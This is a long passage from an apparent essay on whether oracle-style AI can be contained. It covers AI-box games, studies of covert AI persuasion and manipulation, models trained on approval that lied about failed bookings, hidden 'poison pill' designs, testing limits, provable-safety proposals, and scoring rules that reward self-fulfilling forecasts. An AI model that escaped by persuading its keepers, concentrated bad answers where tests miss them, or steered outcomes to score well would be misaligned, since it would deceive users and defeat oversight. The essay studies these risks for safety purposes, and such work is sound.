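
In 2002, Yudkowsky was arguing with people who could not imagine anything an AI might say that would make them release it. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat, with the doubter as gatekeeper. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and would win a small sum if they had not released it by the end. Nathan Russell played for 10 dollars in March and David McFadzean for 20 in July, and both released the AI. Yudkowsky later played three more games for far larger stakes. He won the first and lost the other two.

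The players agreed to reveal only the result, so nobody else knows what he said. This was meant to keep onlookers from deciding that they would have held firm, but it also keeps them from judging whether the same words would work on a real guard. One of the gatekeepers who let him out said he had tried to be indifferent to the money and mainly wanted to see the methods. Someone guarding a real superintelligence would presumably take the job more seriously, though a real AI would also have more to offer.

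Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. That range assumes gatekeepers picked at random, but Yudkowsky's were people interested enough in the question to play. After winning a game as the AI, another player, Tuxedage, played two more to find out whether the win was skill or luck, and lost both. Yudkowsky calls his own results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They show that one person can sometimes talk another out of a firm resolution through a text channel, but they don't show how often this happens.

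The rules also exclude the kind of influence that the argument about oracles mostly concerns. If the gatekeeper accepts a complex blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to get loose, the AI still hasn't won, because the gatekeeper has to release it voluntarily. So a gatekeeper could do everything that Alice does and still win the game.

### Champions, canvassers and a machine

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

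| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many then came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

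The AI seems to have won mainly because it wrote more. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was wrong.

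This is some of the best evidence that a narrow channel makes an AI less persuasive. The 2012 study of oracles predicted that persuasion would take longer over such a channel, and an oracle that can say only "yes" or "no" cannot make 37 claims. But the AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world when limited to fifty words at a time, which is fairly tight by the standards of today's chatbots.

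In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence. So the AI could change what people did as well as what they said they thought, although it is easy to give away part of a pound that a researcher has just provided.

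Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered a follow-up survey, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation. One conversation would therefore contribute little to a plan that takes decades. An AI that people consult every day could keep renewing its effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

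### Eight weeks of hidden argument

An oracle with a long-term plan would probably prefer to persuade people repeatedly without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this kind of persuasion on 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used a chatbot built for the experiment. After four weeks of ordinary use, some of them got a version with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. For eight weeks it did so whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

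The hidden campaign moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could easily have been chance, but a broader measure that combined three questions showed a small effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. Midway through, Velez and colleagues added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40 per cent of the group still never encountered the argument. Even those who did encounter it changed their views only about a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to make its case were no more persuaded than the rest. A sentence or two in passing seems to persuade people only weakly. It also wasn't entirely hidden, since these users rated the chatbot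 as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The contrast between 1 and 21 points is probably overstated. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards and dropped a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later. If that effect faded as much as the AI's did in the British experiments, 21 points would shrink to about 3 within months. A 1-point effect can also matter. In the example of the hundred towns, it would raise the AI's chance of a majority from about 46 to about 54 per cent, which might decide a close vote but is far from control.

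These results count against slow, hidden persuasion by present systems on political questions, especially because Velez and colleagues chose a policy on which few people have settled views. The results are weaker evidence about an AI that never mentions the subject on which it wants to change people's minds, because the chatbot was instructed to mention basic income openly, at most once per conversation. An AI with its own aims could instead choose which examples to give and which considerations to leave out, like the oracle that answered "undetermined" to questions about preventing disease.

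### When there is no opinion to change

Hidden steering looks more effective when people have no view to defend. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to pick a book from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search engine or an AI. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling the participants. Persuasion by the AI nearly tripled how often people chose sponsored books. Few people start with a firm opinion about which of several thousand books they want, and choosing a slightly worse one does them little harm.

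*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, found mixed results for larger decisions. In the financial task, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. They then talked to an AI secretly promoting one of the funds, or read cards slanted in the same way, and divided the money again. The AI persuaded more people to favour the fund it promoted than the cards did, and more people staked a bonus on their choice after talking to the AI. It was much less effective with health supplements. When it had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, it was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had.

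Akbulut and colleagues also compared that AI with one told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. In the financial and political tasks, the manipulative version did no better on most measures. The AI seems to have needed few such tactics to steer investors, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor steered the judge without lying to her.

Some people follow an AI's suggestions without the AI having to argue for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of any one kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they included people who asked Claude what to write to a partner or relative and apparently sent its words unchanged. A few later told Claude they regretted it, with remarks such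 as "it wasn't me".

This is much closer to Alice's position than a debate about basic income is. If the AI's first three recipes for a solar cell work, she has a good reason to try the fourth. None of these experiments tests that kind of trust, because the funds and supplements were invented and participants could not learn from experience whether the AI's advice was good. A proper test would give people an adviser that was right for several months, then let it favour one of several equally good options and count how often they chose that option. Until somebody runs such a test, the 1-point result is weak evidence of how much an oracle could influence a ministry that had grown its last three harvests from the oracle's seed.

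### Learning to please

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI what to argue for. Training could also give an AI an incentive to manipulate people. Developers often train models partly on human ratings, and a model can get good ratings by making users feel helped, whether or not it has helped them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to win approval from simulated users. It learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, and to encourage harmful habits in users who would approve of this. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible, it learned to recognise them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests often failed to reveal the problem. The study shows how such behaviour can arise, but not how common it is in commercial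 systems, because the users were simulated and the model was weak.

Real users do reward some of the same things. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' judgement received more thumbs-up ratings than usual. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated their satisfaction with an ordinary AI at 4.41 out of 5, and with a version that had an objective manner and flattered them less at 3.76. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of building a commercial chatbot, the developers decided against training directly on such signals. One reason was that people tended to press thumbs-up while saying goodbye, so a model could score well by being charming at the end of a conversation.

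Training on approval can therefore produce an aim that users would reject if they understood it, as the argument's fourth premise requires. But that aim is poorly suited to gaining control, because the easiest way to please people is usually to agree with them, which leaves their opinions unchanged. Velez and colleagues used a separate model to predict which replies users would like, and it scored openly persuasive replies well below the subtle ones. An aim of winning approval in the next minute also gives a model no obvious reason to influence which power stations a country builds over thirty years. That would require a much longer-term aim, which these experiments did not produce.

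### Would a superintelligence be much more persuasive?

Today's models already outdo the best human persuaders they have been tested against, at least in text. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a study in which almost 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 models. Models trained on more data were only slightly more persuasive, and telling a model to fill its arguments with facts made more difference. If the volume of facts is what persuades people, even a superintelligence may be limited by how much a person can read in a quarter of an hour.

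Among people, too, skill seems to make surprisingly little difference. In the British experiments, elite debaters and ordinary members of the public differed by less than 4 points. AI models do differ in persuasiveness, however. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive. Something other than how much the models write may explain part of the difference between them, and further training could improve that quality.

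None of this rules out a method of persuasion that no person or current model has found. A superintelligence might also be far better at choosing whom to talk to, and when. But some of the obstacles in the eight-week experiment lay outside the chatbot. A more capable chatbot would notice more chances to persuade, but it could not make people interested in basic income, and they would still talk to friends, read newspapers and use rival chatbots between conversations.

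An AI's advice is more likely than its persuasiveness to keep improving as models do, since a better model can design a better solar cell even if it argues no better than its predecessor. A superintelligence could therefore gain much more influence with hardly any change in how persuasive it is. Experiments that measure only opinions would miss most of that growth.

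## Whether checking the answers makes them safe to use

An engineer who can check an AI's design herself does not have to trust the AI. The argument's fifth premise is that people do not notice what is happening or cannot undo the results. That premise would be false if checking caught every harmful answer before anyone acted on it, however persuasive or far-sighted the AI was. Checking works best in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof line by line, no matter who wrote it.

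### The provability oracle

The "Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle" is a thought experiment about an AI whose every answer must pass such a check. It is named after Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of mathematics. The thought experiment appears near the end of an imaginary conversation between a sceptic and an optimist who wants to build an AI that only answers questions.

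The optimist first puts the machine in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link to send its answers to Earth. The sceptic replies that a superintelligence might use the chamber in some way nobody has thought of. The optimist adds layers of simulation and decides not to tell the machine about humans, but the sceptic thinks it could work out a great deal by studying its own code. The optimist then limits the answers to a few bits and proposes asking which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. The sceptic distrusts even this answer, because the machine might pick the policy that helps some later, hostile AI.

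In the optimist's final proposal, people no longer ask the AI for advice. They choose a theorem in advance, and the AI sends its proof to a mechanical checker, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not. Thermite then destroys the checker. The sceptic grants that this complete system might work but says it is now useless.

The concession about safety seems reasonable. A sound checker outputs 1 only if the theorem follows from the axioms, so however clever the AI is, it can decide only whether to supply a proof, and perhaps when. Its keepers can deal with the timing by reading the result at a fixed hour. They cannot make it prove everything it is able to prove, so it could still influence them a little by withholding proofs, like the oracle that answered "undetermined" too often. Fixing the whole list of theorems beforehand would help, because the AI could not then change the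 next question by withholding a proof, but people could not follow up on anything they learned.

The Riemann hypothesis illustrates the charge of uselessness. The optimist suggests asking whether it is provable, and the sceptic asks how that would save the world. The sceptic, who works on AI safety, says that most of that work is thinking up theorems rather than proving them, so the box would have advanced the field by perhaps a week or a month. When the optimist offers to let the AI suggest theorems as well, the sceptic objects that this would again give it a rich channel, through which it could influence the design of future AIs.

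### What happened to the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the points at which a certain function equals zero. The hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. A formal proof is one that somebody has checked exhaustively, usually with a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

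The proof took months to find but far less time to check. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists an independent checker that checked all of it in under 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result the next day. Their volunteers confirmed that experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, that the code ran without errors, that it proved this statement rather than a similar one, and that several separately written checkers accepted it. They ran the checkers on an inert copy in case the original contained malicious code.

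Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Dozens of other people also compiled the code, and two of the checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false theorem. These safeguards would matter if anyone suspected Claude of hiding an error in its own proof.

Such care is necessary because a valid proof may prove something other than what readers think. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses hundreds of papers that OpenAI released in October. According to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes from his post, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader could still have taken the checked code as a guarantee of that theorem.

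The provability oracle would have given mathematicians a single 1 and destroyed everything else it produced. Alpöge published the whole proof, which is a far wider channel. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, or more than 25,000 of the ten-page printouts that Bostrom imagined an oracle producing. Torres also notes that the checks establish the theorem without explaining the proof, so mathematicians have to study the code to learn more.

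People are already relying on one AI to tell them what another AI's proof is about. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the proof's code, shows all 175,187 files, sorted by field of mathematics. A language model wrote many of the labels after reading a digest of each directory.

A proof checker confirms that every step in a proof is valid, but the AI still chooses the steps. Most theorems have many possible proofs, and mathematicians pick up ideas from whichever one they read. An AI with its own aims could choose a proof that drew talented people into one field, or one so complicated that only an AI could build on it. Nothing suggests that Claude did this, and the influence would be weak, since mathematicians can look for another proof. An AI that could report only one bit could not influence mathematicians through its choice of proof.

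### Whether checked mathematics is useless

The sceptic uses "useless" to mean that the box could not protect the world from the next dangerous AI. This is a very high standard, which many valuable things don't meet.

The box could also produce answers to practical problems, such as a school timetable with no clashes. Millions of timetables may qualify, and an AI that could choose among them might favour one for reasons of its own. The school can remove that choice by asking for the timetable that comes first in alphabetical order. Only one answer is then correct, and the school can find it letter by letter, with a checked proof for each letter. But that timetable may still be a bad one if the school forgot to specify a requirement, such as a lunch break for the younger children.

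Mathematical results can have large practical effects, as cryptography shows. It protects bank logins, private calls and Wi-Fi networks, and helps secure a city's electrical grid (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Much of it depends on mathematical problems being too hard to solve in any reasonable time. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods the internet relies on while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and "have always existed", and the companies did not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

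The companies had told American officials first, and the officials had already responded. In their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, published on 2 December, three cybersecurity agencies wrote that AI's ability to solve open mathematical problems has "real implications" for digital security, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026). An executive order in June had given agencies until 2035 to finish that move, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

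Through the discovery, a few people learned a mathematical fact that had always been true, and governments and companies changed their plans as a result. Even the provability oracle could have had much the same effect. If it had confirmed only that a fast method exists for breaking a certain cipher, and then destroyed the proof, banks would still have had to replace the cipher.

A proof establishes that a statement is true, but not what would follow from publishing it. Anthropic and OpenAI treated these as separate questions. They consulted the government about "what to disclose and when", restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods, all decisions that a proof checker could not have helped with.

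In this case, people decided what to reveal. Suppose instead that an AI searched by itself, found weaknesses in two ciphers, and reported only one. Its proof would pass every check, and banks would move to the other cipher, which the AI already knew how to break. Whoever chooses which truths to reveal keeps some influence, even if the checker catches every falsehood.

The banks' best protection would be to have other people and other AIs attack the second cipher before relying on it. The newer standards have undergone something similar. A few days before the official warnings, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind some of those standards. Matishak and Martin quote the company as saying that the results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The government kept the lattice standards.

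### Inventions with a hidden flaw

Most of the answers people would want from an oracle cannot be proved mathematically. For example, nobody can derive from axioms that a new solar cell will not leak something poisonous after ten years on a roof. Armstrong warned in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that an oracle could trick people with brilliant technology containing undetectable "poison pills". Such an invention would work as promised but also cause harm that no inspection had revealed.

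People have made objects somewhat like this. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes an attack that adds one tiny hidden component to a computer chip. The chip works normally until a rare instruction triggers the component, which makes the chip's security fail.

Ordinary tests are poor at finding such flaws because they check only that something works under the conditions in which people will use it. To show that a pump does nothing except move water, an engineer would have to look for every other effect under all possible conditions. Suppose the pump's controller reads 64 switches, each on or off, and misbehaves for just one combination of them. Trying every combination would take about 585,000 years at a million per second. For a drug or a building material, testers couldn't even list all the conditions to try.

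Armstrong did not say how an oracle would make a flaw undetectable, and this may be harder than it sounds. The flaw has to survive manufacture by people who don't know it is there and who may alter the design to save money. Engineers could also reject any part whose purpose they cannot explain. This rule would work well for a pump, but with an invention far beyond human understanding, engineers could explain so little that they would probably have to reject the whole design.

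### How much a random sample can establish

Armstrong's idea of testing a thousand random answers works only if people choose which answers to test after the oracle has replied. An oracle that could tell in advance which questions were tests might answer only those honestly.

Suppose testers pick 1,000 answers at random and find that every one is correct. If 0.3 per cent of all the oracle's answers were bad, the chance of drawing 1,000 good ones would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is no higher than about 0.3 per cent. If the oracle answers a million questions, that still allows for as many as 3,000 bad answers.

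| Bad answers in a million | Chance that 1,000 random tests include at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

If the bad answers are honest mistakes, ten in a million will hardly matter, and checking a sample is enough. But a misaligned AI could put its ten where they would do the most damage and still have a 99 per cent chance of passing. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a single bad answer in a million, the testers would need to check 950,000 answers.

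The calculation also assumes that testers recognise every bad answer they draw. If they missed half, the limit would double to about 0.6 per cent. If the flaws were undetectable, a perfect score would be no evidence against them. Because Armstrong's tests need questions that people could eventually solve themselves, an oracle could pass them all and still behave differently on questions that nobody else can answer.

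A ministry would do better to check a larger share of answers when more is at stake. It could check every answer about dams and vaccines, but only one in a thousand about office furniture. The AI would then have to do its damage through answers the ministry considers unimportant, which should be harder if the ministry judges their importance correctly.

Computer scientists have also found ways to learn much more from a few random checks. Suppose a colour-blind man doubts that two balls differ in colour. He shows them to a friend, puts them behind his back, and randomly chooses whether to swap them. He then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and would be right twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the man that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the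 difference and does not trust his friend. This is a simple interactive proof, in which a weak checker questions a more capable prover.

*How to Avoid Debate*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the method to AI. Earlier proposals had two AIs argue in front of a judge, and assumed that the AIs were equally able and that one was truthful. The new results let a weak checker verify a long computation by a single untrusted AI, even if the computation draws on human judgements. Among other conditions, they require that a few wrong judgements would not change the outcome. A poll of ten thousand people meets this condition unless it is very close, but a safety inspection of ten thousand parts does not, because if one part has been doctored, a wrong judgement about that part is enough to make the verdict false.

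### Why no procedure can judge every program

An alternative to testing an AI's answers would be to inspect its program in advance and decide whether it will do harm. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no procedure can do this for all programs.

The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can always answer it. If somebody had such a procedure, a programmer could write a program that uses the procedure to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite, stopping if the prediction is that it will run for ever and running for ever otherwise. The procedure would be wrong about this program, whatever it predicted.

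Alfonseca and colleagues then turn any question about whether a program stops into a question about whether a program does harm. For any program T and input I, they construct a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then carries out an instruction that harms people. The new program reaches that instruction only if T stops, so it does harm exactly when T stops on I. Anyone who could always decide whether a program does harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

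For example, a program could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and open a dam's floodgates if it found one. Nobody could have proved this program harmless before November 2026, but anyone can now, because the search will never succeed.

The theorem does not prevent people from judging particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about forty tiny programs, each with five internal states, that in 2016 nobody had proved would run for ever. By 2024 an online collaboration had settled every case of that size, although the general halting problem remains unsolvable.

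No one has to run programs they cannot judge. A regulator could use a checker with two verdicts, "proved safe" and "not proved safe", and ban every program not proved safe. Such a checker can avoid approving any harmful program, but it will reject some harmless ones. The theorem rules out a more ambitious form of control, because Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if its keepers can stop it when it would do harm and let it act otherwise.

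They anticipate this reply, and write that engineers already verify restricted kinds of software for uses such as train scheduling. But they argue that such restrictions would be no use with a superintelligence, because people would want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and for that it would have to take in the state of the world. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about what people will want from an AI, which the theorem does not establish, and a railway that wanted only a timetable could accept the restrictions.

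The theorem also leaves out most of what makes an oracle hard to judge. In the proof, harm is a single instruction that anyone could recognise, but an oracle's program need not contain one. The program may print ten pages and stop, and whether those pages do harm depends on their readers. Requiring the oracle to stop within an hour would eliminate the halting problem, but people would still not know whether to follow its advice.

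### Requiring a proof before use

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose applying the cautious regulator's rule worldwide. People would write a specification, an exact statement of what a program must and must not do. An AI would write the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A checker not written by an AI would verify the proof, and secure hardware would run only programs that have such a proof.

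Finding the proof may take a superintelligence, but Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker with 300 lines of code, short enough for a person to read in an afternoon. The checker applies the same test to a proof whatever produced it, so people could use the work of an AI they did not trust at all, as Drexler hoped. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the finished programs will generally not be neural networks, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, because those are too messy to verify. Instead, a neural network would discover a method and a conventional program would carry it out.

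Tegmark reported rapid progress in his talk *Provably Safe AI* (2025). When people supplied both the program and the specification, AI could prove that the program met the specification in 96 per cent of cases, up from 68 per cent a year earlier. When people supplied only the specification, AI produced a working program and its proof in 82 per cent of cases in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. The Lean figure is probably well out of date, given what Claude and Alpöge wrote in Lean a year later. A low success rate would in any case slow the work without making it less safe, since the checker rejects failed attempts.

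An error in the checker would be much more serious, because a false guarantee about a dam does more damage than a false theorem in a journal. Buzzard mentions that Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness. Proofs also depend on their assumptions. The hardware in this scheme would check cryptographic signatures before acting, and signatures are secure only while the mathematical problems behind them stay hard to solve. The discoveries of December 2026 show that such an assumption can fail even when no proof contains a mistake.

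The main objection is that there is no agreed formal specification of "harmless to society". Tegmark's group is verifying the messaging app Signal, and for an app like this people can state the most important requirement exactly: only the sender and the recipient can read a message. But a police chief who wants to read some messages and a dissident who could go to prison for hers would disagree about whether the app does harm, even if both accepted the same proof that it works.

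Tegmark and Omohundro know this, and they set aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" to begin with easier ones, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Meeting the easier requirements would make it much harder for an AI to escape from a box, and could protect power stations and laboratories from attack. But it would do little to stop an oracle that acts by influencing the people who read its answers.

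An agriculture ministry could demand a proof that its irrigation software never empties a reservoir. A proof that a new wheat variety will leave the country free to change supplier would require an exact definition of that freedom and a mathematical model of how farmers, seed companies and students choosing their courses will behave for the next fifteen years, and it would apply only if they behaved as the model assumes.

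Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, but to use an AI's help to make sure the specification covers everything they care about. This would be useful, since people overlook things, but it would also give the AI the kind of rich channel that the sceptic refused when the optimist offered to let the oracle suggest theorems. If the AI failed to mention the one requirement that would have stopped it, every later proof could still be valid.

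## Removing the AI's reason to manipulate

A checker can stop false answers, but an AI can still choose among true ones to serve its own aims. The remaining option is to make the argument's fourth premise, that the AI prefers outcomes people would reject, false. An AI with no preference about what happens after it answers would have no reason to favour one proof, wheat variety or grant over another, however much it could communicate.

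Accuracy seems a suitable aim for such a machine only as long as nobody acts on its forecasts. Under that condition, a machine that aims only for accuracy seems to have nothing to gain from a bank's collapse or a country's dependence.

### How accuracy can reward a bank run

People who pay for forecasts often use a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. One such rule gives a score of −(F − o)², where o is the forecast and F is what happens. For a yes-or-no event such as rain, F is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the chance of rain is q, the expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (q − o)². The forecaster can make the second term zero by honestly reporting o = q. The first term depends on how unpredictable the weather is, which the forecaster can't change.

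An oracle sometimes can, if people act on its forecasts. The quantity q(1 − q) is largest when an event is as likely as not, and falls to zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. So an oracle can improve its score by making events more certain. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Three forecasts are self-fulfilling: if the AI says 10, 60 or 90 per cent, that is what the chance of a run becomes. Their formula gives these average penalties:

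| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run once people have read it | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

The AI does best by announcing that a run is certain, even if it has no wish to harm the bank. The announcement is slightly wrong, since the bank survives about one time in twenty, but it makes the outcome so predictable that the AI does better than it would with any of the three honest forecasts.

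Other scoring rules have the same problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single honest forecast in which some other forecast scores better. Rubi and Johannes describe an extreme version of the worry in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. They note that life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or controlled by a hostile superintelligence.

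Most work on scoring rules avoids this problem by assuming that a forecast can't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper in which McCarthy assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person asking "can influence the predicted event". That assumption is reasonable for forecasting rain, but not for an oracle whose users want to act on its answers.

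### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed alongside the low-bandwidth oracle, makes McCarthy's assumption true in the only cases that earn a reward. Somebody asks about a quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle gives its answer, o. A random draw then decides what happens to the answer. Usually the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally there is an erasure event, E. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits until the true value of F is known and scores the oracle on it. The reward is

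R = I_E · S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't.

The oracle has to choose its answer before the draw, and it can earn something only if the answer stays hidden. With the squared rule, its expected reward is the chance of an erasure multiplied by

−[Var(F | E) + (E(F | E) − o)²].

If nobody reads the oracle's answer o, F has expected value E(F | E) and variance Var(F | E). Neither depends on o, because an unread answer can't affect F. The oracle therefore does best by forecasting o = E(F | E).

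Suppose the bank has a 12 per cent chance of a run when no forecast appears. The counterfactual oracle then forecasts 12 per cent. If it forecast a certain run instead, it could cause a panic only when it receives no reward, and its average penalty when the forecast is hidden would rise from about 0.11 to 0.88. Persuading a reader to open the box would also gain it nothing, because its reward is set to zero before anyone reads the forecast.

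Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 invented companies whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw a forecast. When investors saw one, a company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The oracle was a simple neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and it learned only from cases in which nobody saw its forecast.

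A company that would earn 6 without a forecast earns 4.2 plus 60 per cent of the forecast if investors read one. A forecast of 6 therefore raises its profit to 7.8, while a forecast of 10.5 produces a profit of exactly 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would give 10.5, raising the company's profit by three quarters. The counterfactual oracle learned to forecast 6. Its error fell to zero when its forecasts stayed hidden, but not when investors read them, because the experiment's formula then put every profit 30 per cent above the forecast.

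This confirms that a network trained with this reward learns the behavior the algebra predicts. A network this small could not have planned an escape under any reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a superintelligence would behave.

### What the design cannot answer

A machine must be able to score the oracle's answer without any person reading it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if doctors still test the treatment when its answer is hidden. Alice's request for a better solar cell is harder to score. An automatic laboratory would have to build and test the cell without anyone looking at the design, and the laboratory itself would then be acting on the oracle's output.

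Scoring is also slow. If one answer in a hundred goes unread, it takes 100,000 questions to produce a thousand scored answers, and a forecast about farming fifteen years from now can't be scored until then. Users would also have to let some important answers be erased unread. If a ministry exempted urgent questions from erasure, the oracle would have no reason to answer them well.

Even a perfect answer describes only what would happen if nobody received it. Suppose the oracle forecasts 20,000 deaths from influenza, and officials read the forecast, buy vaccines and cut deaths to 5,000. The forecast was a useful warning even though it did not come true. The design is much less useful to officials who want to know what will happen after they take the oracle's advice.

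A second oracle can make the design fail. If an erasure hides the first oracle's answer and its users ask another oracle, the first can anticipate this, and E(F | E) then describes a world in which people read the second forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. That rule is hard to enforce between rival companies. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but accounts for the effect of the other's.

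Suppose investors in the invented companies respond to whichever forecast reaches them. If the second oracle forecasts 6, the first should forecast 7.8, the profit if investors see only the second forecast. The second should then forecast 8.88, and the two forecasts keep rising until both reach 10.5. Each oracle correctly predicts what would happen if its own answer stayed hidden, yet together they reach the self-confirming forecast that a single counterfactual oracle avoids. To prevent this, each would have to predict what would happen in a world where no oracle exists or could exist. Rubi and Johannes say nobody knows how to train for that, because there is no such world in which to score the answers.

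### One question at a time

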